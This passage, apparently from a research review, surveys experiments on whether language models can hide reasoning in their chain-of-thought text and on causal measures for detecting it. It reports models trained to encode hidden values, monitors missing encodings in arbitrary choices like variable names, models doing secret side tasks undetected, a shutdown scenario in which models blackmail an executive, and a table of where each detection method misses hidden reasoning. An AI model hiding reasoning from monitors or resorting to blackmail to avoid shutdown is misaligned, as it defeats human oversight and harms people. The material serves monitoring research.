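| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

The figure for Opus 4.6 is hard to believe as a filler effect. The model had only 150 problems, all chosen because it couldn't answer them directly, so filler would have had to help it solve at least 85% of them. At least 78 of the 128 must have come from the two arithmetic types. Yet when Karpov repeated those two types with part of the prompt removed, the model solved only 5 problems with filler that it did not solve with hidden reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 often wrote out its reasoning when told not to, and something similar may have inflated the filler score here.

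The comparison is also slightly biased against hidden text, which counted as a win only if the monitor missed it, a condition that didn't apply to the full stops. For the two GPT models, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In these results, hidden text gave none of the five models a clear advantage over meaningless text.

Prompting is a weak way to find out what a model could learn, however, and Karpov did no training.

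### Three ways of drawing the skill out

Schulz and colleagues compared the three skills under prompting and two kinds of training. The hidden calculations included keeping a running total and tracking a ball under five moving cups. A program checked whether the text contained the right intermediate values, and the monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated from 1 to 10 how suspicious the text looked. The models did the calculations in their visible answers because models have limited control over their chains of thought, so a failure there might have reflected poor control instead of an inability to reason in encoded text.

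Given only instructions and worked examples, several of eight leading models could hide a given message accurately without looking suspicious. When they tried steganographic reasoning, the models were either accurate or inconspicuous, but essentially never both. The first few hidden values were usually right, and the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first steps silently and then wrote down the results, which would be hidden messaging rather than reasoning in the text. On the cups task, no model tracked the ball better with steganographic reasoning than with no written reasoning at all.

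Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training on steganographic reasoning, it got 69% of the hidden values right, compared with 50% for guessing. It was reliable on the first of five values and close to chance from the third onwards.

Those failures could mean that the model never happened to produce the behaviour, since reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that occurs. Schulz and colleagues removed that obstacle with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. Encoded reasoning then took at most 200 steps to learn. The table shows how many steps the other two skills took to reach 95% accuracy on the hidden values. The figures in brackets show how many times longer steganographic reasoning took than messaging.

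| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 (20×) | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 (9.7×) | 500 | 2,300 (4.6×) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 (2.4×) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 (2.7×) | 300 | 900 (3.0×) |
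| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the 11 combinations, but took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence of inability, because Qwen on the cups task and Inkling on the running total received only twice as many steps as messaging had needed. Qwen needed far more than twice as many to succeed on the running total.

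Qwen also improved unevenly in that run. It produced no fully correct hidden sequences until step 4,300, and got fewer than 10% fully correct until about step 9,500. It then passed 90% within roughly 900 steps. A developer who tested for the skill only occasionally during training could find almost no sign of it and then miss when it appeared.

### The exception: text full of arbitrary choices

The packing puzzle described earlier gave very different results. Of nine models given only instructions and examples, only GPT-5.5 could keep a hidden tally in its list of attempted packings. It got all 24 hidden values right, and its final hidden answer was correct 92% of the time. Without written reasoning, it scored 46%, about the same as guessing.

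With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to getting 100% of the hidden values right within about 20 steps, while its text looked less and less suspicious. Schulz and colleagues then rewarded only the final hidden answer, which is closer to how developers train models. Under this setup, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30 and also filled in the hidden values, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. Its text was more noticeable, with an average suspicion score of 5.2, but the score was still falling when training stopped.

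The larger model learned that using the code would help, but it did not invent the code, since the prompt had described it in both cases.

Schulz and colleagues attribute the exception to the cover text, which requires little real work. Because the choice of packings is largely arbitrary, the task becomes little more than encoded reasoning. They note that records of AI agents at work contain many similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program.

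This is a problem for a detector that starts from apparent relevance, because a judge has no reason to mark a variable name as out of place. Even in ordinary prose, the monitor rated most of the hidden formatting as no more suspicious than untouched text. Schulz and colleagues note that a monitor given the encoding could read it, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know the encoding.

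### Testing whether the hidden text does any work

A trace full of correct hidden values may still have no effect on the answer, because the model could compute each value internally and write it down without using the written value later. Error injection tests for this by changing one value in the trace, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue.

In an invented example, a model adds 5, 3, 7, 2 and 4, and at each step records the running total's remainder after dividing by three. The correct values are 2, 2, 0, 2, 0. A researcher changes the third value from 0 to 1. A model that reads its own trace will continue with 0 and 1, because it adds 2 and then 4 to the wrong value. A model that recalculates from the original numbers will continue with 2 and 0.

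Schulz and colleagues did this on eight runs in which a model had learned steganographic reasoning, with 180 continuations for each run. In the two packing-puzzle runs, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. For Qwen on the running total, the share rose from 2.5% when the error was in the first value to 45% when it was in the fourth, and was between 80% and 95% when it was in the fifth or later.

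So Qwen seems able to recalculate three or four steps silently but relies on its text after that. The failed prompting and reinforcement learning runs broke down at about the same point, which supports the view that those models were only writing down what they had already computed.

Results were more mixed for other models. On the running total, 53% of Inkling-Small's later values followed the error and 24% returned to the correct sequence. For Nemotron-3-Super, which had the same training, 28% followed the error and 43% returned to the correct sequence. Many values matched neither sequence. Whether a model uses its hidden text therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

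Schulz and colleagues call their evidence "good, but not conclusive", for two reasons. The first is that a model may be able to do the task without reading its text. It can compute a running total in parallel, so correct answers are weak evidence that it used the text. Following the cups silently should be impossible over a long enough sequence, but a model with many layers may still manage about ten moves.

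The second reason is that error injection only tests cases where the text and the silent calculation disagree, and a trace with a wrong value in it is unlike anything the model normally writes. The test shows which of the two determines the answer in those cases, but not which one the model uses when they agree. A model might usually calculate silently and follow the text only when it finds a conflict. The same doubt applies to the coin-flip check by Skaf and colleagues, which also gave the model a wrong value.

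Better accuracy is even less reliable as evidence of encoded reasoning. In 2025 Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state with about 76% accuracy when told to encode it in its answer, compared with 72% otherwise. GPT-4.5 was no longer available when Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment, so they used seven models of similar ability, and two improved. Much of the gain came from the instructions, which also explained the hidden task more fully than the comparison prompt did.

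After that correction, the two models kept advantages of 3.7 and 5.3 points under one of the two codes. But nobody could read the hidden states from their text at better than chance, and answers with more accurate codes were no more likely to be correct. In the one case Schulz and colleagues checked, letting the model write a full answer without mentioning a code gave no benefit. They suspect that trying to encode something in each sentence made the models work through the task one move at a time.

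### Evidence from released models

Schulz and colleagues give three possible reasons why nobody had reported steganographic reasoning in a released model: training puts little direct pressure on reasoning text, models have limited control over that text, and the skill is hard to learn. Their experiments address only the third. They applied the strongest methods mostly to small and medium-sized models, and tested leading models only with prompts. If the difficulty comes from how much computation fits into one forward pass, models that can compute more without writing may learn the skill more easily, though they will also need it less.

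In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview did not appear to reliably hide or misrepresent the step-by-step reasoning in its text. It based this partly on a test in which paraphrasing the text did not reduce the model's accuracy in mathematics, so the direct evidence covers only that subject. Anthropic also disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Such exposure can teach a model to change how its reasoning looks, and Anthropic did not know whether it had a significant effect.

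Models seem to be getting better at controlling their reasoning text. On one test of secret side tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of cases with long chains of thought, compared with roughly none for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling their reasoning text and at completing such tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". These results don't show that models can encode hidden reasoning in their text, because a model can also keep a secret by leaving it out.

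Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, thinks this is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence because it comes from tests. A model with strong covert abilities might recognise a test and behave differently.

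## Measuring how much a piece of text changes the answer

Error injection works when a researcher already knows which values a trace should contain. Someone checking an unfamiliar trace doesn't know this, and needs a causal weight for every sentence instead. To calculate one, researchers can delete the sentence, alter it, or let the model write a different one. They can then ask for the answer immediately or let the model finish reasoning first. The same sentence can have a high weight by one measure and none by another. Researchers designed these measures for ordinary reasoning, and most of them can miss hidden reasoning.

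### Stopping the model early

The simplest method cuts the trace off after a sentence, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer. *Thought Anchors* did this 100 times at every sentence. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the difference between the model's answers when the trace is cut just before the sentence and just after it.

The study measured that difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, for the same possible answers:

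D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The sum runs over every answer a. The result is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. In the invented weekday example, 58% of rollouts without "Time flies." ended in Friday, compared with 94% of rollouts with it. If all the other weekdays count as one answer, the divergence is 0.58 × ln(0.58/0.94) + 0.42 × ln(0.42/0.06) = 0.54. Swapping p and q gives 0.34, so the order has to stay the same throughout a study.

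Calculations score highest on this measure because they shift the forced answer more than any other type of sentence. But a calculation may only carry out steps already set by an earlier plan, and the plan itself scores low. Right after writing a plan, the model still can't solve the problem, so its forced answers are as bad as before.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) similarly tracked the model's answer probabilities after each reasoning step. They found a sharp boundary where the model usually moves from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. The steps after the boundary leave the probability unchanged. Stopping at the boundary shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance.

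*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that a large jump marks when the answer becomes fixed, but that it does not show that the step at the boundary caused the answer. The model may still reach the same answer from the remaining text if someone cuts the trace just before the jump.

### Letting the model finish

Resampling gives plans a fair chance, because the model gets to act on them before it answers. The procedure in *Thought Anchors* has four steps:

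1. Keep the trace up to the point just before sentence S, and sample 100 rollouts. In each one, the model writes some new sentence T where S used to be and continues to an answer.
2. Keep the trace up to and including S, and sample 100 rollouts.
3. Calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. This is the resampling importance of S.
4. Discard every rollout from the first set in which T means much the same as S, and calculate the divergence again. This is the counterfactual importance of S.

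As a formula, with A′ for the answers in the first set and A for those in the second:

counterfactual importance(S) = D( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) )

The sign ≉ means "not similar in meaning". To compare meanings, the researchers used a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted two sentences as different if the similarity of their lists was below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and resampled sentences.

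They applied this to DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, on ten competition-style mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. Calculations were the most common type of sentence, at 32.7%, followed by recalled facts at 20.1%. Yet plans (15.5%) and expressions of doubt (14.0%), which include turning back from a failed attempt, had consistently higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. A second small model, built on Llama, showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems.

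Resampling also shows whether a sentence causes a decision or only indicates one already made. In a later experiment on hiring decisions, 99% of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no, but the sentence had almost no effect on the answer because the earlier text had already determined it.

### From 20 bits to 19

In one of the 20 traces, the question is how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

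The model started with the wrong method, and by sentence 11 it had concluded that the number has 20 bits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, its rollouts reached the right answer less and less often. Sentence 13 began, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal", and the chance of a right answer rose sharply. No other sentence in the trace had a higher counterfactual importance.

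The model then calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal. This is between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it takes 19 bits to write. The model identified the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the arithmetic, and, in sentence 66, gave leading zeros as a possible explanation.

*Thought Anchors* lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. Two led to the right answer. In one, the model proposed converting to decimal first, and in the other, it proposed converting the number step by step. In one of the three that led to wrong answers, the model wrote the first digit as 0110, which shows the troublesome leading zero.

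Sentence 13 therefore mattered because it chose a method that avoids the zero, although it contains no result. Forcing an answer does not reveal its role, because the model had not yet converted anything when it wrote the sentence. The example also shows why the researchers filter by meaning. One rollout has "Let me try converting the number to decimal first..." in place of sentence 13, which is nearly the same as the original. Resampling importance would treat that rollout as a case without sentence 13, and so understate the sentence's effect.

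### Advantage and sampling error

KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards a particular answer or away from it. Du and colleagues also point out that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They use a measure from reinforcement learning called advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V is the probability that a rollout from s reaches a chosen result, and Q is the same probability after the model adds a. The result can be the correct answer or the answer the trace ended with. Using the trace's own answer suits monitoring better because it also covers wrong answers. In the geometry problem described earlier, the step that uncovered the wrong sign had an advantage (Q − V) of 0.42.

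V and Q are both estimates from a limited number of rollouts. If the true probability is p and each estimate uses n rollouts, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). With n = 50 and p near 0.5, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.10. A sentence with no effect would then appear to move the answer by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time.

The usual standard for a reliable test is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To meet it, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.28 with 50 rollouts on each side and 0.20 with 100. Detecting a shift of 0.10 takes 2.8² × 0.5/0.10², or about 390 rollouts on each side. In a trace of 144 sentences, testing every sentence at a 5% false alarm rate would produce about seven false alarms even if no sentence had any effect.

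Du and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts they need by pooling neighbouring steps. They assume that V stays level for a while and then jumps, so all the steps in a level stretch provide evidence about the same probability. Twenty-five steps with 50 rollouts each give 1,250 rollouts. The method has three stages:

1. An algorithm divides the series of V estimates into level stretches. The researchers set it so that it would divide a truly flat series no more than 2% of the time.
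2. They keep a jump only if there is at least a 95% probability that it is larger than 0.10.
3. They keep it only if the data place it at one particular step.

The algorithm found 17,310 jumps, of which 10,061 passed the size test and 7,563 passed both tests. In simulations, the method identified the right step for about three quarters of jumps of 0.20 and about half of jumps of 0.15. Steps that passed made up only about 2% of steps in traces from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.5% when it used its longer reasoning mode.

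The method assumes that a probability stays level between jumps, which is wrong when the probability climbs gradually. In simulations where the climb took five steps, the method wrongly credited a single step 81% of the time. It also never flags a jump that reverses at the next step. Du and colleagues estimate that gradual climbs affect a small minority of real traces, but reasoning spread across a long run of filler might well produce a gradual climb.

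The measure can also show that a whole trace has little effect on the answer. Qwen3-1.7B read 100 stories and judged whether someone in each had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that passed the test. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, because the model was already likely to give that answer when it began to write.

### Hiding a sentence from later text

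Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its influence through the sentences that follow. *Thought Anchors* uses attention suppression to look for direct effects. The researchers leave the text unchanged but block every later token from attending to one sentence, at all layers. They then use KL divergence again to compare the model's predictions for each later token with its original predictions, and average the results over the tokens in each later sentence to get a score for every pair of sentences.

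In the base-16 trace, the method linked the decision to check the first answer (sentence 12) to the statement that the answer was now 19 (sentence 43). It also linked that statement to the question of why the two answers differed (sentence 65).

The scores agreed only weakly with resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 across the 20 traces. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two methods rank all sentence pairs identically. The correlation was positive in 19 traces and rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this agreement substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. It is still too weak for a detector, because the choice of method would largely determine which sentences are flagged.

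Suppression scores also don't match the connections a reader would see between steps. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch after mapping how each step in 1,260 traces builds on earlier ones, for example by drawing a conclusion from them or checking them. Either suppression is a poor guide to what the model uses, or the model uses its text differently from how a reader would expect. The second possibility is the one that matters for hidden reasoning, but the comparison can't distinguish them. Like deleting text, suppression may itself distort the model's predictions.

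A cheaper alternative deletes pieces of text outright. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one piece at a time, run the model once over the rest, and record how likely it still finds each later piece. They then fit a simple sum:

score of a later piece = baseline + the effects of all the earlier pieces that are present

The score is the average log probability of the piece's tokens. In a test on school mathematics problems of how well the weights matched the model's behaviour, this approach did up to 15–30% better than attention suppression, depending on the model.

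The drawback of the shortcut is that the model never writes anything new. Deleting sentence 13 from the base-16 trace leaves the whole decimal calculation in place, which still makes 19 the likely answer, so the method would miss most of the effect found by resampling.

### Altering the numbers

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure a step by changing its contents slightly. They add or subtract 1, 2 or 3 from the numbers in it, then force the model to answer. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it. They do this twice, once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text altered as well. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

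TTS = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

Here y is the answer the model gives after the full trace, C is the earlier text, s is the step, and C′ and s′ are the altered versions. The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier text is unaltered. The second shows whether the step can still lead the model to the answer when the earlier text has been altered.

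Suppose a trace contains a correct double-check. With sound working before it, altering the check might leave the probability of the answer at 0.95. With altered working before it, the original check might give a probability of 0.80 and the altered check 0.20. The score would be ½ × (0 + 0.60) = 0.30, whereas a test of the intact trace alone would have given zero. (These figures are invented.)

Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect "decorative". On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare, with 2.3% of steps scoring above 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing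 the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

They also found signs that the score reflects something inside the model. They took the difference between the model's internal states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the model's state at a step they had altered. In cases where the 7-billion-parameter model had ignored the altered step and answered correctly, this made it give a wrong answer 50% of the time, compared with 2% for a random change of the same size.

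Calling a low-scoring step "decorative" still claims more than the evidence supports. A low score means that small changes to the step's numbers did not affect the answer when the model was forced to answer immediately. The model may have been able to solve the problem without the step, or the step may have influenced later reasoning that the forced answer cut off.

### Edits that models ignore and ideas that come back

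Researchers who replace a sentence by hand risk writing something the model would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters, using a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate. They wrote some of these themselves and got others by resampling the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning.

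Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The table shows how the models responded in the text immediately after the inserted sentence, in this scenario, a similar one about whistleblowing, and mathematics.

| | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model ignored a handwritten sentence** | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
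| **Model ignored a resampled sentence** | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| **Model changed its plan after a handwritten sentence** | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| **Model changed its plan after a resampled sentence** | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

The models were about twice as likely to ignore handwritten sentences in the first two settings, but the pattern reversed in mathematics. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections to mathematics depend less on context. In the blackmail scenario, the immediate reactions differed far less than the final decisions. A model can apparently change course after an edit and then gradually return, so a test of only the next few sentences would overestimate the edit's effect.

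Models can also restore an idea that someone has removed. To deal with this, Macar and colleagues resample from the target sentence and look for anything in the new text with a similar meaning. If they find it, they resample again from that point, and they repeat this until the idea stays away. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

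counterfactual++ importance(S) = D( p(A′ | no later sentence ≈ S) ‖ p(A) )

They applied this to 20 blackmail traces from each of four models. The traces contained sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which look like an obvious motive. These sentences had the lowest resilience of any type, disappearing after one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points if a model chose blackmail about half the time. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. The ordinary counterfactual measure had shown little difference between the types.

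The survival sentences show the reverse mismatch, because they look decisive but change almost nothing. Their importance may even be zero, since with two possible outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, chance alone produces a KL divergence of about 0.01 on average. Macar and colleagues present the result as a failure to find an effect, not as proof that the models had no drive to preserve themselves. Such a drive could operate without appearing in the text.

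Small effects need the same caution when a sentence looks irrelevant. In the hiring experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Noting that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate of yes decisions by 5.9 points. The sentence "Okay, let's see." lowered it by 1.6 points for one résumé and raised it by 2.0 for another. The bilingual effect could be a real bias against information unrelated to the job. The effect of "Okay, let's see." has no consistent direction and may well be noise, but a detector with a low threshold would flag it as a mismatch.

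### Where hidden reasoning escapes

The table applies the measures to three kinds of hidden reasoning. The entries follow from how each procedure works, not from tests on models that hide their reasoning.

| Measure | Filler the model always writes | A code in the wording | The same hidden value in two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced answer** | Can detect it | Can't separate wording from meaning | Credits only the first place |
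| **Resampling importance, advantage** | Gives zero | Can't separate wording from meaning | Can give zero for both |
| **Counterfactual importance** | Has almost no rollouts to use | Discards the most useful comparisons | Can give zero for both |
| **Attention suppression, deletion** | Can detect it | Can't separate wording from meaning | Can give almost zero for both |
| **True-Thinking Score** | Misses it if the filler is a count | Misses it if the sentence also contains numbers | Can credit both |

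The True-Thinking Score misses hidden computation that a model does while counting from 1 to 100, because changing 37 to 39 leaves the model the same number of positions to compute at. If a sentence contains numbers, the method changes only those numbers, so any information encoded in the other words remains.

**Wording.** Suppose "Time flies." encodes the remainder two in its number of words. In some rollouts the model might instead write "Time passes quickly.", which means the same but has three words. If the answer changed in those rollouts, that would be strong evidence of a code. But counterfactual importance would probably discard them, because it keeps only replacements with a different meaning. It would keep a rollout in which the model wrote "Let me divide 100 by 7", but there the meaning and the wording both change, so a high score can't show which of the two mattered. Resampling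 importance keeps both kinds of rollout without separating them.

**Text the model always writes.** If a model writes the same filler every time it reaches a certain point, resampling from just before that point brings the filler back. The answers on both sides are then the same, and the measured weight is zero however much the model needs the filler. Du and colleagues derive the exact relationship. If π is the probability that the model writes the step, then

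A = (1 − π) × (Q − average Q of the alternatives)

Suppose a filler passage raises the chance of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.80, and the model writes it 98% of the time. Its advantage is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, and detecting a shift that small would take about 70,000 rollouts on each side. Counterfactual importance would in principle measure the full 0.30 difference, but only about two of its 100 rollouts would lack the filler, and *Thought Anchors* warns that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

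Du and colleagues don't regard a score of zero here as a mistake. If a model always works out part of a logical formula, the step that does so adds nothing to a prediction of the model's answer, even though the answer depends on it. Giving that step a zero is reasonable for finding turning points in a solution. But a monitor for hidden computation has to detect the dependence, which requires deleting or replacing the text, and the edit itself can cause damage.

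**Repeated information.** A model could store the remainder in two separate idle remarks. Deleting either one would leave 94% of rollouts ending in Friday, because the model could still read the other. Deleting both might reduce the figure to 58%. Each remark would therefore appear to have no effect when tested alone. Testing pairs would reveal the effect, but a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs. Wei and colleagues tried a version of their method that also removes random pairs, roughly one for each piece of text. In a trace of that length, it would have about a 1% chance of testing the right pair.

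The resilience procedure was designed for ideas that come back, but it identifies them by meaning. If one remark was about time and the other about the weather, it would count the first as gone even though the second still carried the number.

Information can also be spread across so many sentences that no single one contains much of it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 traces in which it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each trace into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 rollouts from each point. The share of rollouts ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, but this difference showed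 up only across many traces.

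## Judging relevance, and how often ordinary reasoning shows a mismatch

A detector that looks for mismatches also needs a score for how relevant each piece of text appears. The three main ways to get this score can give different results for the same sentence. Even when a model is reasoning normally, judges and human readers find it hard to tell which steps affect the answer, so a mismatch can easily have a harmless explanation.

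### Three scores for one sentence

The cheapest score is similarity to the question. A program turns the question and the sentence into two lists of numbers, u and v, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional to each other and 0 if they have nothing in common. The lists can be meaning-based embeddings, which *Thought Anchors* used to compare sentences, or word counts that give rare words more weight, as in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026). Either way, a sentence that only repeats the question scores very high.

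A judge can instead rate whether the text serves the task. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls a step relevant if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. It separately rates whether the step follows logically from earlier ones, which it calls coherence. Six experts in mathematics education labelled every step in 200 solutions, with three on each solution. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw only the question and the steps so far, matched the relevance labels on 91.5% of steps for primary-school problems and 87.3% for harder ones.

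Those percentages make the judge look better than it is, because most steps are relevant and it could score well by calling nearly every step relevant. A mismatch detector depends on the rarer irrelevant steps. On macro-F1, which gives relevant and irrelevant steps equal weight and where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.74 and 0.71.

The third option is to have a judge predict how much a step matters. Nikankin and colleagues asked the judge whether the rest of the trace would still support the answer if the sentence were deleted. Du and colleagues asked for the step's advantage, which is the change it makes to the chance of reaching the trace's final answer. These scores are predictions of causal weight, so a mismatch only means that the prediction was too low.

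A model wrote "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" while working out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence shares no words with the question, so its word-count similarity is zero. A judge rating usefulness might well accept it, because working in steps suits the problem, but a judge predicting importance would probably call it removable, because the instructions from Nikankin and colleagues list narrating the approach as typical of removable sentences.

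When Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted the sentence in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, the model's output three sentences later changed from "Each sprint is 60 meters" to a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find". Whether this effect counts as a mismatch depends on which of the three scores the detector uses.

### Testing judges against measured importance

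Du and colleagues compared judges' predictions with measured effects. Their main experiment used traces from Qwen3-1.7B, with its longer reasoning mode off, on 180 mathematics problems from six sets. The model answered each problem ten times, and the researchers ran 50 rollouts from every step. They called a step consequential if its effect met the size and position criteria described earlier, and only 1.8% of steps did.

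The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step to be rated. Du and colleagues also trained a critic from each of the four models, using the measured values from 80% of the traces on five of the problem sets. The critics received the same text as the judges but produced a number directly.

Because so few steps are consequential, a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore used PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. It uses the judge's ranking of the steps from most to least important. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of steps so far that are truly consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from zero to one.

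Suppose a trace has two consequential steps and a judge ranks them second and tenth. Precision is 1/2 at the first of these steps and 2/10 at the second, so the average is 0.35. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of steps that are consequential, here roughly 0.02.

Even a perfect judge could not score 1 in this experiment, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. To estimate the best achievable score, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half and used one half to predict the other half's labels. This gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6.

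The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge scored 0.021, no better than chance. Du and colleagues also had the judges estimate the chance of the final answer before and after each step, and subtracted one estimate from the other. Judges of every size scored at chance with that method.

Training helped much more with traces that ended in a wrong answer than with those that ended in a right one:

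| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **PR-AUC of trained critics** | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| **Noise ceiling for PR-AUC** | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| **Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5%** | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| **Noise ceiling for that share** | 61–62% | 72% |

The results for wrong answers may look better than they are, because the consequential step in those traces is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a correct solution.

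A stronger judge might do better, since the untrained judges improved with size and all of them were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But the critics hardly improved with size, which suggests the text contains too little of the information they needed.

### What the text leaves out

A step's advantage depends on what the model would have written instead, which the trace doesn't show. In the geometry problem described earlier, two self-checks read almost alike, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer. A judge that reads the rest of the trace can see that the second check uncovered a wrong sign, but not how often the model would have found the error without that check.

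Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure and a stronger judge. They took traces from five open-weight models on competition mathematics and removed as many steps as they could while the model still gave the right answer in at least four of five attempts. They then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify steps from a balanced mix as removable or essential. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

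A small classifier reading the internal states of the model that wrote the trace was right about 80% of the time or more. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini, because the researchers trained the classifier on labelled steps and gave Gemini only instructions. But a text-only model trained on the same labels also did worse than the classifier.

The examples show that a sentence's wording is a weak guide to whether it can be removed. "Let's analyze." was removable, but "Let's compute vectors." was essential in its trace. Similarly, "So include." was removable, but "So remainder 3." was essential. Stock phrases such as "okay" and "let's see" were only weakly related to the classifier's predictions, as was word overlap with the question.

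Importance is not entirely specific to one model, though. A classifier that used the internal states of a second model reading the trace predicted the labels about as well. The second model had the same text as Gemini, so the information can be at least partly recovered from the text by using a model's internal states. A monitor might therefore do better by examining a judge's internal states than by asking the judge for a rating.

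### Steps that don't follow, and steps that are missing

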